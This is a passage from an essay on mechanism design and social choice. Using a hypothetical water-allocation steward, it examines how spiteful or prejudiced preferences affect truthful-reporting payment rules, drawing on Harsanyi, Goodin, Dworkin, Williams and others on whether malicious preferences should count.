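In the third case, the new schedule doesn't affect Dev's water, but he hates Ana and would pay up to 120 to stop her from gaining 50. He truthfully reports −120, blocks the schedule and pays a tax of 100. Ana, Ben and Chloe lose their gains. Dev's objection is sincere because he reported what the schedule is worth to him, and the mechanism treats it like any other loss of 120.

Real people show this kind of spite. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes "money burning" and "Joy of Destruction" games, in which some people make others worse off even at a cost to themselves.

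If Dev also cares how much money Ana has, reporting his true loss may no longer be his best choice. In the original example, claiming a loss of 90 instead of 60 raises Ana's tax by 30 and costs Dev nothing, so he gains from the lie only if he is spiteful.

Compensation can even reward spite. If the schedule does Dev no harm but he values it at −60 because he dislikes Ana, a fixed offer of 70 leaves him 10 better off. If he wished her well, he would accept the schedule without payment. Bierbrauer describes the same effect in *Harry Potter and the Welfare of the Willfully Blinded*, using a cake. Harry enjoys seeing Draco eat, while Draco envies every piece Harry gets. A planner who counts both feelings gives Draco the larger share, which punishes Harry for his kindness and rewards Draco for his envy.

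Many mildly hostile people can do more harm than one person who hates intensely. Suppose the schedule would bring water worth 5 to each of 20 newcomers, and 1,000 townspeople would each pay 0.20 to keep them away. The steward rejects the schedule because the townspeople's reported losses of 200 exceed the newcomers' gain of 100. No townsperson is pivotal, so none of them pays anything for objecting out of prejudice.

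The philosopher Bernard Williams used a similar case against utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one that produces the most total welfare. He imagined a majority so prejudiced that merely knowing a minority was present upset them, and asked whether their discomfort should count at all (recounted in Chang 2000, *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*). The economist Amartya Sen compared a government that takes money from a rich person to give to a poor one with a government that lets one person torture another for pleasure. Most people see a moral difference even if the gains and losses are identical, but a steward that looks only at reported values can't distinguish the two cases.

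The philosopher R. M. Hare replied that such examples are unrealistic. He argued that no real Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh their suffering, and that our ordinary moral principles aren't designed for imaginary cases. Chang answers that the hatred needn't be extraordinarily intense. The 1,000 townspeople each felt only a little hostility, and for any level of hatred and suffering, the persecutors' satisfaction outweighs the victims' suffering if there are enough persecutors per victim.

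### Excluding malicious preferences

Harsanyi, a utilitarian, wanted to exclude such preferences. He first distinguished *manifest* preferences, which people's behavior reveals, from *true* preferences, which they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. If Dev hates Ana because he wrongly believes she poisoned his cattle, his true preferences don't include harming her.

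Dev might still want to harm Ana after learning the facts. Harsanyi would exclude this preference too, along with any other that comes from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He based utilitarian duties on goodwill toward other people, and argued that goodwill toward Dev can't oblige anyone to help him hurt Ana. Dev would remain a member of the moral community, but "not with his whole personality", because his malicious preferences wouldn't count.

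This explains why others needn't serve Dev's spite, but not how to identify it. Harsanyi admitted he had no clear criterion for separating legitimate interests from illegitimate ones, and cited the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart as taking the opposite view. Resentment is especially hard to classify. If Ana's grandfather stole a water right from Dev's family, Dev's wish to deny her more water might be malice, a demand for justice, or both.

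In his 1986 essay *Laundering preferences*, the philosopher Robert Goodin tried to justify excluding perverse preferences mainly by appealing to what people themselves want. Dev may wish he didn't hate Ana, in which case ignoring his hatred respects his own judgment. People may also agree to give up their preferences about one another's lives so that others will do the same. Goodin argued that even a sadist depends on other people's respect for the victim, because humiliating someone is satisfying only if that person has dignity to lose.

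A bargain of mutual restraint works among four neighbors who might each annoy the rest, but it does little for a small, despised minority, whose restraint the majority will never need. Goodin conceded that such minorities have to rely on the majority's moral principles.

Goodin distinguished excluding preferences from restricting outcomes. The steward could restrict outcomes by guaranteeing the newcomers a minimum supply of water whatever anyone reported, without needing to know why the townspeople objected. Goodin thought such rights insufficient, because counting degrading preferences at all disrespects the people they target. Rights are still the easier safeguard for a steward trying to avoid judging motives. But they would help Ana only if she had a right to the extra water that Dev wants to deny her.

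Public discussion may discourage some malicious objections. Goodin argued that people suppress selfish and spiteful preferences when they decide things together, partly because they can't easily defend them in public. He cited observers of village meetings in Thailand, who found that people often voted differently from how they had said they would, as concern for the community grew during the discussion. A sealed report removes that pressure, because Dev sends the steward a number and never has to tell his neighbors what it is for. Goodin acknowledged that even open discussion would not filter out malice held as a matter of principle, and that policymakers would have to disregard it themselves.

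The philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a more general test. BLTC Research's *Preference* explains that he distinguished personal preferences, about what one does or gets oneself, from external preferences, about what others do or get. He wanted to ignore external preferences to avoid counting some people twice. If 10 of Ben's reported 30 comes from his pleasure at Chloe's gain, the total includes her gain twice, once in her report and again in his.

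Ignoring external preferences excludes Ben's kindness as well as Dev's spite. It would also exclude Dev's objection if he made it because the schedule would ruin people downstream whom the steward hadn't consulted. It could even exclude his objection to flooding the spring if he thinks the spring is sacred no matter who owns it.

Bierbrauer points out that maximizing welfare can't settle which preferences to count, because that has to be decided before welfare can be measured. Excluding preferences can also reduce welfare as originally measured. In the example of Dev's spite, the old schedule is better by 20 if every report is counted, and the new one is better by 100 if Dev's is ignored. Dev would say that the steward had made the group worse off. People who agree that private choices are nobody else's business can accept such exclusions, but as Bierbrauer notes, someone who believes in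 censoring other people's books may not.

### Truthful reports and legitimate objections

The third premise of the case for payment rules was that the steward doesn't need to judge whether anyone is sincere. That remains true for people who act alone and meet the theory's assumptions. But the premise seemed attractive because it would free the steward from judging objectors, and the steward still has to decide how much Dev's 30 should count, whether to cap his objection when he refuses to name a price, and whether his hatred of Ana counts as a loss. The steward can set weights and caps without knowing anyone's motives, but it can't identify spite without knowing them.

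If the steward announces that it will ignore malicious objections, Dev will say that he is worried about his crops. The pivotal tax gives him a reason to state the amount truthfully, but not his motive. The steward would again have to work out whether he means what he says.

The steward could instead count only effects it can check, such as changes in the water reaching each user's land. Dev's spite would then count for nothing, because his water stays the same, but so would his objection to flooding the spring if the spring lies outside his land. The steward would no longer be judging Dev's motives, but it would have decided in advance that some sincere objections don't matter.

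The users could decide among themselves which preferences to count. In *Aggregating Wrong Preferences*, Segal and Zhou (2026) study groups whose members don't want to give weight to preferences they consider wrong, such as those that harm others. Members may still compromise with people who think society should accept such preferences even though they are wrong. Segal and Zhou propose two methods that combine preferences in two stages.

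If users were asked to judge one another's preferences, they could misreport those judgments too. In the original example, Dev's loss of 60 is real and Ana pays a tax of 10. If she could persuade the group that he objects out of malice, the steward would ignore his report, and she would no longer be pivotal and would avoid the tax. If his loss were 120, the accusation would be worth 50 to her, because the schedule would go ahead instead of failing.
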